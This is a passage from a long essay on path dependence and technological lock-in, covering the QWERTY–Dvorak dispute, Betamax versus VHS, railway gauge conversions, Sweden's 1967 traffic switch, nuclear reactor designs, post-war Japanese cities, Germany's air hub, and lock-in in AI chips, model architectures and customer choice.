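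Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the early tests cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Undoing that would raise the gain from about 8 words a minute to nearly 16, still less than the Dvorak group's 24, so the averaging explains only part of the difference. But Dvorak had a strong interest in the result. He owned the patent and had received at least $130,000 from a Carnegie body for earlier keyboard research. Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, reported that Dvorak had run the 1944 experiment personally.

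Strong ran a separate test for the US General Services Administration, which published it in 1956. Ten government typists trained on the Dvorak keyboard for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to match their old QWERTY speeds. They then continued training while ten QWERTY typists of similar skill began a parallel course, and the QWERTY typists improved faster. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) adds that the Dvorak typists were also less accurate. Strong advised the government against switching.

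Strong's study was better designed, because it matched the groups and gave both extra practice. But it involved only twenty people, and the Dvorak typists all had old habits to overcome. It is decent evidence that retraining experienced typists was a bad investment, but much weaker evidence about which layout a beginner should learn. Time magazine reported that children at a University of Chicago school learned twice as fast on Dvorak's keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis object that Dvorak's published research compared pupils at that school with older students at ordinary high schools, who took different tests.

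Later studies found much smaller effects than the Navy's. In 1973, after 104 hours on the Dvorak keyboard, six typists at Western Electric were 2.6% faster than before. In 1978, typists at Oregon State University had regained up to 97.6% of their old speed after 100 hours. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, notes that three ergonomic studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis put Dvorak ahead by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. Liebowitz and Margolis had treated such gaps as no clear advantage, but Kay points out that in ordinary competition a product that is 5% better usually wins unless something blocks it.

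A gain of that size might still not justify retraining. Suppose a typist needs 100 hours to regain the old speed, then types 5% faster. If the training hours produce nothing useful, making up for them takes another 2,000 hours of typing, about a year of full-time work. Someone who types for an hour each working day would need about eight years.

If the Navy's ten-day figure is right, the lack of interest is much harder to explain. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that retraining would then have repaid its cost at least 23 times in a year, and they doubt that employers with large typing pools would have ignored such a return. David had suggested that employers wouldn't pay to train typists who could take their skills elsewhere. That makes sense if training takes years to pay off, but by the Navy's estimate a typist who stayed for a month would have more than repaid the cost. David's explanation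 therefore works better if Dvorak's advantage was small.

### Why the letters are where they are

Neil Kay, an economist at the University of Strathclyde, used probability to test a popular story about QWERTY's origin. According to the story, Remington put the letters of TYPEWRITER in the top row so that salesmen could type the word quickly. The word uses seven different letters, and the top row has ten of the 26 letter positions. If someone placed the letters at random, the chance of all seven landing there would be about one in 5,000. Kay concluded that somebody had arranged them deliberately.

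That calculation rules out random placement, but Sholes wasn't placing letters at random. It also tests a pattern people noticed afterwards, and a different word in the top row might have inspired a different story. Kay later became more doubtful too. Galbraith and Kay call David's version unlikely because the evidence suggests Sholes's partner, James Densmore, coined "typewriter" as a single word.

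The other story is that Sholes used a list of common letter pairs, such as TH and HE, to keep their typebars apart. The early machine had 44 typebars in a circle, and neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam. Kay found that a random arrangement had a better than even chance of separating the twelve most common pairs. An alphabetical keyboard would have separated them all, so such a list would hardly have helped.

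There were only 18 other characters to put between the 26 letters, so some letters had to be on neighbouring typebars. QWERTY did this with letters that English rarely puts together, such as X and D. Kay checked this using Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of 145,000 words. Typing the book on QWERTY would have moved neighbouring typebars one after the other only 146 times, compared with 5,599 times on an alphabetical keyboard. Galbraith and Kay give a figure of 2,358 for Dvorak's layout.

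In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay (2013) repeated the exercise with *A Tale of Two Cities* on a Remington model from 1896. Neighbouring typebars moved in succession about once every 860 words with QWERTY, every 27 with Dvorak and every 14 with an alphabetical layout. Kay also argues that the French, German and Italian versions of QWERTY swapped a few letters so that neighbouring typebars would again carry letter pairs that were rare in that language.

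Liebowitz and Margolis treat QWERTY's spread abroad as further evidence of its quality, since American habits should have had little influence on typists elsewhere. But other countries' keyboards were small modifications of an existing design, often for the same kind of machine, so they are much weaker evidence than if several countries had invented QWERTY independently.

Galbraith and Kay go further and present the layout as part of a clever business strategy. They examined about 600 letters and documents, mostly from Densmore's papers, and found that the inventors cared a great deal about typing speed but rarely mentioned the keyboard. A patent that Sholes obtained in 1878 shows QWERTY in a drawing but does not claim it. Galbraith and Kay infer that Sholes was hiding the principle behind the layout, since a patent would have revealed it to competitors.

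The jamming figures are strong evidence of good design, but the evidence for secrecy is weaker. Few of the letters mention the layout, which could also be because it didn't seem important to the writers. In one that does, from November 1872, Densmore told a stepson that changing the layout made "little or no difference", though it was better for all the machines to be alike.

By about 1900, typewriters that let people see what they were typing had largely replaced Sholes's design. Their typebars could still collide, but placing rarely paired letters side by side mattered less, and computers have no typebars. QWERTY survived both changes, so the problem it solved in 1873 can't be the reason people still use it.

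Galbraith and Kay argue that QWERTY is still a good layout, partly because it often lets typists alternate hands, which tends to be faster. Four of the five most common three-letter combinations alternate hands, and Galbraith and Kay rate QWERTY better on this measure than Dvorak's layout and several others across common two- and three-letter combinations. But they compared only fifteen letter combinations and didn't time anyone typing them. In a 2011 paper, Kay interpreted much of the same history as support for David, because a solution to a temporary problem had become a permanent standard.

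### Accidents and avoidable mistakes

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. A child who happens to part their hair on the left may do so for life, and would have been no happier with a parting on the right. In the second degree, people come to regret a choice, but nobody could have known better when they made it. In the third degree, people knew enough to choose a better option but didn't, or could profitably switch to one now but don't.

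They argue that only the third degree is a market failure. Buyers can't act on information that nobody has, and switching later may cost more than it's worth. Dvorak's layout didn't exist in the 1890s, so not choosing it then can't have been an avoidable mistake. The Navy's ten-day figure matters because, if it were correct, offices would have been passing up a large, well-known gain for decades.

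This classification leaves very little room for market failure. If getting everyone to switch together would cost more than the benefit, Liebowitz and Margolis say there was no feasible alternative. If it would cost less, they expect someone to find a way to profit from organising the switch. The classification is useful for deciding whether a government should have intervened, but less useful for judging how bad an outcome is. If advanced AI left humanity permanently stuck with institutions that everyone came to regret, the outcome would still be bad even if nobody could have foreseen it.

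People arguing about QWERTY also confuse whether the outcome was accidental with whether it was inferior. An accident can produce a good standard, such as a country's choice to drive on the right, and a poor standard can be inevitable. Perhaps any early typewriter industry would have adopted a layout that prevented jams, and typists' habits would always have kept it in use on computers, which don't jam. If so, rerunning history would produce much the same keyboard every time, even if a better one were possible today.

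David has a reasonable case that the contest was still open around 1880, because 5,000 machines were a small lead in a market about to grow enormously. Liebowitz and Margolis unintentionally strengthen his case with newspaper reports of many typing contests besides the one in Cincinnati in July 1888, which a popular history credits with making QWERTY's superiority clear. Frank McGurrin, supposedly the world's only touch typist, won that contest on a Remington. In a demonstration the following February, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. McGurrin had won a five-minute contest in New York with 95.8 words a minute. The texts may not have been equally difficult, but the results make it hard to believe that QWERTY won simply because people could type faster on it.

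The jamming figures suggest that QWERTY had a real advantage on the most common kind of machine, which would make the contest less open. But Galbraith and Kay found that some other layouts, such as one with V and J swapped, would have kept rare letter pairs together about as well. Some layout of this kind may have been likely to win, but which one did may have been a matter of chance.

The evidence suggests that Dvorak is at most slightly better than QWERTY, at least for experienced typists. That doesn't settle whether the market chose badly in the 1890s, because the alternatives then included the Ideal keyboard, which wasn't in the tests at the centre of the dispute.

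### How Betamax lost its lead

Home video is the other standard example, and people often say the better product lost through bad luck. Sony introduced its Betamax recorder in 1975, and the Japanese company JVC followed in 1976 with VHS, which used an incompatible cassette. Figures in *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) show how Beta, the Betamax format, lost its lead.

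| Year | Beta's share of the two formats' production that year | Beta's share of all such machines made so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 100% | 100% |
| 1976 | 61% | 64% |
| 1977 | 56% | 58% |
| 1978 | 40% | 48% |
| 1980 | 34% | 39% |
| 1982 | 28% | 32% |
| 1984 | 20% | 26% |
| 1985 | 8% | 20% |
| 1988 | 0.3% | 11% |

Beta accounted for 58% of all the machines made by the end of 1977, but only 40% of those made in 1978. If the number of existing users were all that mattered, Beta should have stayed ahead, so something else must have pushed the market toward VHS.

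Popularity also mattered less at that stage than later. In the late 1970s, three quarters of American owners bought no recorded tapes. They used their machines mostly to record television programmes, and blank tapes were easy to find in both formats.

Recording time probably had a lot to do with the change. The first Betamax recorded for one hour, because Sony wanted a cassette the size of a paperback. JVC chose a larger cassette that held two hours, enough for most films. Sony reached two hours in March 1977, but the American company RCA wanted a machine that could record a whole football game. JVC's parent company, Matsushita, put 70 engineers on the problem, and in two months they doubled VHS's recording time to four hours. RCA began selling the four-hour machine that summer for $1,000. Zenith, which sold Sony's machines under its own name, cut its price to $996, but VHS was outselling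 Beta in the United States within months.

Sony's dealings with other manufacturers also hurt it. Sony had begun preparing its factories before it asked other companies to adopt Betamax, so it was reluctant to change the design. In 1975 it refused Hitachi a licence, partly because Hitachi would have needed Sony to supply complete machines at first. JVC readily supplied machines for other companies to sell under their own names, and let its partners help improve VHS.

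By the end of 1976, Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi had joined JVC in backing VHS, and Matsushita publicly adopted the format in January 1977. In 1978, VHS manufacturers could make 126,000 machines a month, compared with 65,000 for Beta manufacturers. Matsushita alone could make 100,000.

### Rental shops and the end of Beta

The network effect became much stronger in the 1980s, when people began renting films. American sales and rentals of recorded tapes doubled every year from 1982 to 1986. Shops stocked more VHS tapes because more customers had VHS machines, and the larger selection gave new buyers another reason to choose VHS.

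VHS had a head start. In 1978, RCA gave buyers two free films with each machine through a deal with the tape company Magnetic Video, which eventually made 2.4 VHS tapes for every Beta tape. By 1980, VHS brought in an estimated 70% to 90% of American tape dealers' revenue.

Beta's sales rose every year until 1984, even as its share fell, because the whole market was growing quickly. That year Zenith switched to VHS. Beta production then fell from about 6 million machines in 1984 to 3.4 million in 1985 and 1.1 million in 1986.

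Cusumano and colleagues think that without the rental boom, VHS would probably still have won in the long run, but Beta might have survived as a second format. We can't tell from market shares alone whether they are right, because by the time rentals became important, VHS had more users, manufacturers and films, all of which helped it at once.

### Quality, luck or strategy

Liebowitz and Margolis attribute VHS's win over Beta mainly to recording time. They argue that the larger VHS cassette always allowed a better combination of recording time and picture quality, so the better product won. Cusumano and colleagues give more weight to alliances and mass production. They found no lasting difference in features or price, and think Beta's picture may have been slightly better.

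The two accounts are fairly compatible, because RCA rejected Betamax for its short recording time and then brought other American companies over to VHS. Neither account supports the claim that Betamax was obviously superior and lost by bad luck.

An outcome can depend on deliberate decisions and still be contingent, although Cusumano and colleagues contrast deliberate strategy with chance. Sony's leaders thought they had lost an opportunity by compromising with rivals on an earlier professional format, so they were less willing to compromise on Betamax. If they had drawn a different lesson, or made the cassette slightly larger, Sony might well have won Matsushita over.

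In Arthur's model, the order in which thousands of customers happen to arrive decides which technology wins. A few decisions by a few companies seem to have mattered more in home video, and better foresight could have changed those decisions.

### What is left of each case

David's account of how typists and machines came to depend on each other has held up much better than the ten-day figure. It explains how a keyboard could outlast the problem it solved, even if each office and typist behaved sensibly. Liebowitz and Margolis are right that nobody has shown a large loss from this. But they also argue that rival keyboards must have had no real advantage because entrepreneurs failed to sell them. That assumes a better keyboard would have won, which is the point in dispute. If Dvorak's layout is a few per cent faster, QWERTY could last indefinitely with little loss to anyone.

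VHS did not last nearly as long as QWERTY. According to a case study from NYU's Stern School of Business, Sony began making VHS recorders in 1988, and JVC earned little on its investment because it shared the technology openly. DVDs and then streaming replaced videotape. QWERTY outlived the typewriter because people could use the same skills on a computer, whereas VHS tapes could not be played in a DVD player.

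## Railways, reactors, airports and cities after shocks and planned switches

Wars and governments have sometimes disrupted cities and transport networks more violently than any experimenter could. Some of these cities and networks returned to their old state, and others settled in a new one. In a few cases, people deliberately switched a whole network from one standard to another.

### A railway gauge from the coal mines

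A railway's gauge is the distance between its rails. Trains usually fit only one gauge, so connecting railways have a strong reason to choose the same one. More than half of the world's railways use 4 feet 8½ inches (1,435 mm), which Puffert traces to horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle, England. The engineer George Stephenson knew that gauge from the mines and used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for many others. His main rivals for the contract had planned a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches.

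Puffert reports in *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* (2000) that many American engineers visited Stephenson's railway. Some copied its gauge exactly, while others concluded only that the rails should be about five feet apart. In Ohio, the promoters of one early railway reportedly bought a locomotive left over from a cancelled order because they liked its whistle, then built their track to its gauge of 4 feet 10 inches. Their line soon connected with Cincinnati, Columbus and Cleveland, and most of the state's railways adopted its gauge.

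In the South, most of the first railways used a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, but they stayed small. A line from Charleston with a 5-foot gauge became the start of a route to the Mississippi, and later railways adopted its gauge.

By the 1860s, eastern North America had nine regions, each with its own usual gauge. From an average point on the network, a train could reach only about 18% of the continent's track without meeting a different gauge.

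Arthur's model of competing technologies would not predict this patchwork, because it assumes that everyone benefits from joining the majority, whereas a railway mainly benefits from matching its neighbours. Puffert built a version of the model in which railways are squares on a grid, and the company building each one chooses a gauge based on its own preference and the gauges of neighbouring lines. *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (2001) applies it to Britain, continental Europe, North America and Australia. The simulations usually produced uniform regions that differed from one another, and the outcome depended on which gauges the first companies preferred and the order in which the remaining lines were built.

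North America's patchwork of gauges didn't last. By 1890, a train starting from an average point could reach about 90% of the network. Railways had begun to carry much more grain from the Midwest to the East, and most of these shipments started and finished on track of 4 feet 8½ inches. The railways in between, in Ohio and Ontario, therefore had the most to gain from converting. Once they did, the combined network gave other railways a strong reason to convert too.

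The winning gauge's early popularity had not been enough to produce this result. Its share of newly built track fell from 87% in the late 1830s to 44% in the early 1860s, as other regions grew faster. A local gauge could survive while most trade was local, but not once goods had to cross the continent. In the two-basin equation, this growth in long-distance trade would be a change in h, the outside conditions.

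The most important accident in the choice of gauge probably happened in England. In the 1860s, 4 feet 8½ inches still accounted for more than half of North American track, so its later dominance there was not very surprising. But if Stephenson had worked at a different mine, or his rivals had won the contract, the common gauge might well be wider today. Many modern engineers would prefer a wider gauge, although Puffert reports that they expect only small gains from it.

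### Converting the South in two days

By the early 1880s, the South was the last large region with a different gauge. Workers at its borders had to unload freight or lift each car onto new wheels. A railway at the edge gained little by converting alone, because the change of gauge would move to the other end of its line, and a railway in the interior would cut itself off from its neighbours.

A few lines with close ties to the Midwest converted anyway, which put their southern competitors at a disadvantage. In February 1886, the main southern railways agreed to change together. Gross (2016), in *The Ties that Bind*, describes how they coordinated the change through the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, a cartel that normally fixed freight prices. Traffic stopped on the evening of 30 May. Crews pulled up spikes, moved one rail three inches inward and hammered the spikes back in. By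 midday on 1 June, they had converted 13,000 miles of track to 4 feet 9 inches, which was close enough to the northern gauge for the same trains to use both.

The change was cheap because most of the money spent on building a railway goes into preparing the ground, which the crews could leave as it was. Gross extrapolates from one large railway's accounts to a total of about $1.2 million. Puffert's estimate of $150 a mile for track and equipment implies closer to $2 million.

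Gross also used the cartel's records to measure what the railways gained. Across 52 routes from northern ports to southern towns, freight sent all the way by rail more than doubled on the shorter routes relative to freight sent partly by steamship. The effect shrank with distance and disappeared at about 740 miles, since one delay at the border matters less on a long journey. Total freight didn't rise detectably, because the cartel kept its prices the same. Gross estimates that competing railways would have passed on most of their savings and carried about 20% more trade.

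Without the cartel, the railways might also never have converted. It gave them a place to agree on a date and made each of them take into account the benefits to the others.

Other railways found different ways to change. When a Canadian railway laid a third rail so that trains from the United States could cross Ontario, two American companies paid much of the cost because it connected their lines. The Erie Railroad in New York also added a third rail, which let it run its old wide-gauge locomotives until they wore out. The Pennsylvania Railroad leased lines in Ohio whose gauge was 1½ inches wider than its own. It widened its original track and narrowed the leased track by half an inch each, leaving a half-inch difference that was small enough for trains to run on both.

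### Sweden changes sides

Sweden drove on the left until 1967, although its neighbours drove on the right and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of voters chose to keep driving on the left. In 1963, parliament decided to switch anyway and set up a state commission to organise the change.

The commission had four years to prepare for Sweden's switch to driving on the right. The change took ten minutes on Sunday 3 September 1967. At 4:50 in the morning, the few drivers still on the road had to stop, cross to the right and wait until five o'clock. The project cost about 600 million kronor, including moving signs, rebuilding junctions and replacing buses whose doors were on the wrong side. Accidents fell at first, probably because people drove more carefully, then returned to their usual level.

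No Swedish driver could have started this change alone, and roads had no equivalent of a third rail. The change needed a government that could give everyone the same date and punish anyone who ignored it. The referendum suggests that people may not have wanted to switch even if everyone else did, so the state overruled drivers' preferences as well as coordinating the switch. The number of cars was growing quickly, which gave the government a reason not to wait.

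Sweden and the American South both switched to a standard that their neighbours already used. The network effect pulling each region toward the larger network was stronger than the one keeping it on its own standard. Neither case shows that a population can easily leave the most common standard for a better one that hardly anyone uses, as typists would have had to do to adopt Dvorak's keyboard.

### Networks that stayed put

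Spain's main railway gauge still differs from France's, even though joining the European Union made the difference more costly. Puffert cites an estimate of $5 billion for converting Spain's track. Australia and India kept several gauges for over a century. Regions with an unusual gauge had often built too much track to convert easily before anyone realised how valuable a common gauge would be.

Ownership can also prevent a change that would pay for itself. British railways carried coal in small wagons until the mid-twentieth century. The historian Peter Scott calculated that larger wagons owned by the railways, with suitable track and equipment, would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But mines and other businesses owned many of the old wagons, and the law required the railways either to carry them at fixed rates or to pay high compensation. The railways would also have saved little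 until most of the small wagons had gone. The railways replaced the small wagons only after the government had nationalised both the mines and the railways.

Another historian, Van Vleck, defends the small wagons because they let customers order small amounts of coal and avoid the cost of road transport. Scott found that few customers benefited from this. If Scott is right, the inefficiency was much larger than any that researchers have shown for QWERTY, and it lasted because the railways would have paid for the change while much of the benefit would have gone to others.

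Lock-in can outlast the original equipment. Puffert points out that a company may keep using an outdated machine because it has already paid for it, but only until the machine wears out. This will presumably happen with some of today's data centres. No track or train from the 1830s is still in use, but the gauge survives because track and trains wear out at different times, so each replacement has to fit whatever is left.

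### A reactor built for submarines

Engineers can't convert a finished nuclear reactor to another design, so the industry's standard design can change only through new orders. Most of the world's nuclear power comes from *light-water reactors*, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Other designs use gas as the coolant, or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen.

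In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan argues that light-water reactors became dominant because they had a head start. By Cowan's account, engineers considered other designs better for power stations, but the US Navy had already done a great deal of work on light water for its submarines. During the Cold War, the American government wanted to show quickly that nuclear technology had peaceful uses, and the submarine design was closest to being ready. Each new light-water reactor then gave engineers more experience with the design, which made it the sensible choice for the next one.

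The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International accepts this account. It notes that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate early in civilian nuclear power, but that light-water reactors now lead in both existing capacity and plants under construction.

Nobody has shown that another reactor design would have been better than light water after the same amount of development, because no other design was developed as much. France abandoned its own gas-cooled reactors for light water in 1969. Cowan's theory predicts this switch, since light water had by then gained the advantage of experience, but France would also have switched if light water had simply been the better design.

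Cowan's case is stronger on why light water was ahead when the market opened. The Navy cared most about compactness because the reactor had to fit in a submarine, but compactness mattered much less to an electricity company, whose power stations had plenty of room. Still, this was a different kind of accident from the locomotive with the attractive whistle, because the Navy had good reasons for its choice. Any country that developed nuclear submarines before power stations might have done the same.

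### Japanese cities after the bombing

In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Donald Davis and David Weinstein used the American bombing of Japan in the Second World War to test whether cities return to their old relative sizes after a large shock. The bombing destroyed almost half of the buildings in the 66 cities attacked. Much of the damage depended on luck and military priorities. Planners spared Kyoto because of its historical importance, and a crew bombed Nagasaki only because clouds hid its first target.

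Davis and Weinstein studied 303 cities, most of which had suffered little or no damage, and estimated how much of the population change caused by the war was later reversed. A coefficient of 0 would mean that a city's loss was permanent, and −1 that it recovered completely compared with the others. After allowing for each city's prewar growth, they found −0.76 for 1947 to 1960 and −1.03 for 1947 to 1965. So the typical city had regained about three quarters of its loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965. The margin of error on the second figure is fairly wide, and nearly 30% of the loss could still have been permanent.

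Government spending explains little of the recovery. The four worst-hit cities grew by 55 to 96 percent between 1947 and 1960, and this spending accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth.

A more serious objection is that most of the missing people were refugees, who could go home once houses were rebuilt. In the cities that suffered casualties, deaths averaged only 1% of the population. Davis and Weinstein reply with Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where the atomic bombs immediately killed at least 20.8% and 8.5% of residents. Both cities returned to their earlier growth trends, although Hiroshima took longer. Many Japanese people feared radiation and discriminated against survivors, so newcomers are unlikely to have moved there out of sentiment.

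The obvious interpretation is that Japan's pattern of cities has one attractor, which depends on geography, since the harbours and flat land were still there after the fires. Davis and Weinstein support this with much older records. They ranked 39 Japanese regions by population density and found a correlation of 0.71 between the rankings for the years 725 and 1998, even though Japan had industrialised in between.

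But the recovery doesn't rule out other stable states, because the bombing may not have been severe enough to push the cities into one. Burned cities kept their roads and property boundaries, many of their buildings and most of their people.

*History and Industry Location* (Redding, Sturm and Wolf, 2007) cites studies in which bombing had little lasting effect on population patterns in West Germany and Vietnam, but also two in which some West German cities changed rank permanently. In Japan, the five largest regions' share of the population rose from 25% in 1920 to 41% in 1998. Davis and Weinstein think increasing returns may explain this growing concentration, while geography explains where it happened.

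### The airport that didn't move back

Before the Second World War, Berlin had the busiest airport in Europe. After Germany was divided, West Berlin was surrounded by East Germany, with restricted air routes, and Germany's main air hub moved to Frankfurt. Berlin became the capital of the whole country again after reunification in 1990, but the hub stayed in Frankfurt. Redding, Sturm and Wolf argue in *History and industry location* (2011) that either city could have kept the hub once it was there.

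| Share of German air passengers | Berlin | Frankfurt |
|---|---|---|
| 1937 | 30.8% | 9.5% |
| 1988 (West Germany) | 8.4% | 36.5% |

Between 1990 and 2002, where the data end, Berlin's share drifted down slightly and Frankfurt's rose slightly.

Redding and colleagues explain this with a model based on *sunk costs*, meaning money that can't be recovered once spent. Suppose a hub in Berlin is worth 10 to an airline, a hub in Frankfurt is worth 8, and creating a new hub costs 5. The airline starts in Berlin. If division lowers Berlin's value to 2, the airline moves to Frankfurt because the gain of 6 exceeds the cost. If reunification then raises Berlin's value back to 10, returning would gain only 2, so the airline stays in Frankfurt. With a moving cost of 1 it would have gone back, and with a cost of 7 it would never have left. A temporary shock therefore causes a permanent move only if the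 cost is less than the gain from leaving but more than the gain from returning.

In reality, Berlin's value may not have recovered enough. Redding and colleagues give several reasons to think the remaining difference was small compared with the cost of moving. Frankfurt's location doesn't give it better access to destinations around the world, and the number of local passengers at each German airport is roughly what you would expect from the surrounding population and economy. Frankfurt's lead comes entirely from people changing planes, who go there because it is already the hub. In every other European country they examined, the busiest airport in 1937 was still the busiest in 2002, and it served the country's largest city.

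Accident also helped decide which city replaced Berlin as Germany's main air hub. Before the war, Frankfurt, Cologne, Hamburg and Munich each had about 10% of passengers. Redding and colleagues think Frankfurt pulled ahead because the US military chose it as its European air terminal in 1948. Frankfurt's airport then gained a second runway as the main base for the Berlin airlift, which supplied West Berlin during a Soviet blockade.

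Sunk costs alone make a hub persist by discouraging a move, but they don't make it self-reinforcing. Transfer passengers do, because each new route makes Frankfurt more useful to people on the other routes, and those people help fill the planes. The study doesn't separate the two effects, and its model has only one airline and relies on sunk costs.

The results from Japan and Germany can both be right. The worst of the bombing lasted five months, and people could expect it to end. Germany's division lasted over forty years, and in 1980s polls fewer than 10% of West Germans expected reunification in their lifetime, so airlines had good reason to build hubs elsewhere. Bombing destroyed what was in a city but left the reasons for living there mostly intact, whereas division removed Berlin's reasons for having a hub. One large company can also move a hub, while a city has thousands of employers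 and families who depend on one another.

### Towns that outlived their waterfalls

Japanese geography changed so little that it is hard to say whether people stayed near a harbour because of the harbour or because other people were there. American river towns are a better test, because many of them lost their original advantage. Boats going upriver in the eastern United States had to stop at the first rapids, where workers carried the goods around on land. Towns such as Richmond in Virginia and Augusta in Georgia grew up at these stops, called portage sites. Railways and other changes in transport later made the stops unnecessary.

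In *Portage and Path Dependence* (2012), Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin found that former portage sites are still much more densely populated than otherwise similar places nearby. The sites kept this lead through the twentieth century, which suggests that people and businesses came because others were already there. If usable old buildings had been all that kept people there after the boats had gone, the lead should gradually have disappeared as the buildings wore out.

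Geography fixed where such towns could form, but there were many more possible sites than the modern economy needs. If railways had come before riverboats, the same region might have developed about as well with its towns in other places.

### Doubts about very long persistence

Many economic studies link modern differences between places to events centuries ago, such as the slave trade or the borders of old empires. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly argues that many of these results may be statistical accidents.

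Neighbouring places tend to be alike, so a study that compares them can overstate its evidence. Suppose a country has 200 districts in ten clusters, and the districts within each cluster are nearly identical. A researcher who treats them as 200 separate pieces of evidence has only about ten. The true margin of error is about 4.5 times as large as the calculated one, and a result that seemed to be five standard errors from zero is only about 1.1 away. If the north is richer than the south, almost anything that was once more common in the north will seem to explain the difference.

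Kelly tested this by creating maps of random numbers in which nearby places had similar values. These maps often appeared to predict one another very strongly. Kelly then replaced the historical cause in more than two dozen published studies with these random numbers. In many of the studies, the random numbers explained the modern outcome at least as well as the real history did.

The criticism applies to some studies more than others. Bleakley and Lin compare places close to one another, so broad regional differences are less likely to bias their results. Davis and Weinstein's long-run correlations across Japanese regions are more vulnerable, because neighbouring regions may share climate and history. Their bombing test has the advantage of a known cause and date, but the damage was also partly regional because cities in the far north were mostly out of the bombers' range.

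The historian Gareth Austin's separate complaint is that such studies "compress" history by comparing two distant dates and ignoring everything in between. A region might be poor in 1700 and poor today for unrelated reasons, with a period of wealth in between that the study omits. The German airport records are much less open to this objection because they give yearly figures from 1950. Frankfurt had overtaken Berlin by 1960, and Berlin's share dropped faster right after 1971, when a new agreement made it easier to reach West Berlin by road and rail.

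## The AI industry so far: chips, designs, customers and spending

AI developers buy or rent chips, use them to train models of a particular design, sell access to the models, and spend the income on more chips and research. A lead at any stage could reinforce itself. But a developer may depend on one kind of chip while its customers are free to leave, so each stage needs separate evidence of lock-in.

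### Chips and the hardware lottery

In the essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) describes cases in which a research idea wins because it suits existing chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Good ideas can look like failures for years if they don't suit the machines available at the time. Hooker expects the problem to get worse as chips become more specialised, because unusual ideas will cost more to try.

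Neural networks, the basis of nearly all of today's AI, are the usual example. Researchers knew the main method for training them in the 1980s, but the networks took over only after 2012, when one called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its designers trained it on two Nvidia graphics chips made for video games. Gamers had paid for the chips' development, so AI researchers benefited by accident, much as power companies did from the US Navy's work on reactors.

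Nvidia's software gave the chips a further advantage. CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, lets programmers use graphics chips for general calculation. The more programs people wrote for it, the more ready-made code the next programmer could use, which is a case of increasing returns.

Two things weaken this feedback. Most researchers now write their programs in frameworks such as PyTorch, which act like the converters in Arthur's model by letting much of the same code run on several kinds of chip. The largest customers can also afford to rewrite the code that doesn't carry over, though a university group with two programmers has much less choice. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Anthropic said in October 2025 that it used Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's.

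The market is also growing so fast that the chips already installed give established suppliers little protection. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024. If that growth is steady, about 60% of all the capacity ever installed is less than a year old, and the coming year will add one and a half times as much as exists today. A newcomer that supplied half of those additions would go from nothing to 30% of the total in a year. Google's partner Broadcom recently doubled its shipments of TPU capacity in a single quarter.

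Nvidia's lead reinforces itself, but probably not strongly enough to keep its biggest customers. If they left, they would still depend on TSMC, because it also makes Google's chips.

### The transformer and its rivals

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. Older networks processed text one word at a time. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which keeps the thousands of small processors in a graphics chip busy. The advantage therefore depends on the hardware. In 2022 Nvidia began adding circuits specifically for transformers, so the transformer design now shapes the hardware that favours it.

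*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this could lead the industry to neglect other designs that might be better in the long run. Its example is text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage and then refines it repeatedly, instead of producing one word at a time. Google showed an experimental text diffusion model in May 2025. The example is awkward, though, because the network that does the refining is often a transformer.

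State-space models, such as Mamba from 2023, are a better test. They don't use attention, the part of a transformer that compares every word with every other. When a text doubles in length, attention makes four times as many comparisons, while Mamba's work only doubles. Albert Gu and Tri Dao designed Mamba to run efficiently on the graphics chips already in wide use, so it competed by fitting the existing hardware standard. By 2025 several developers had released hybrids, such as Nvidia's Nemotron-H models, which replace most of the attention layers with Mamba layers.

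A hybrid lets developers change the design gradually, as a third rail once let railways change gauge while their old locomotives wore out. Developers also train new models every few months and can reuse their data, chips and most of their software, so they can try another design without giving up an expensive old transformer.

Researchers can also influence the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before they are widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build those chips.

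None of this shows that the transformer is the best design. As with light-water reactors, no rival has received nearly as much money and attention, so a comparison today partly measures past investment. But switching to another design looks fairly easy. Developers could probably adopt a clearly better one within a few training runs if it ran well on existing chips. Adopting a design that needed entirely new chips would be much harder, which is the case Hooker worries about.

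### Customers who use several models

Unlike a telephone, a language model doesn't become more useful to one customer just because others use it. The main reasons to stay with a supplier are habit, stored data, and software built around the model's quirks.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied customers' choices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many companies' models. New models gained users quickly, and their use levelled off within weeks. Some releases took users from competing models, while others mostly brought in new demand. Many apps used several models at once, which economists call *multi-homing*. Fradkin infers that models differ enough for several suppliers to keep customers and charge a decent price. In the platform experiments, too, two platforms survived when each suited a different kind of user.

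OpenRouter probably makes switching look easier than it is elsewhere, because its customers chose a service designed for switching. A bank that has spent a year testing one model for legal compliance may be much less willing to switch.

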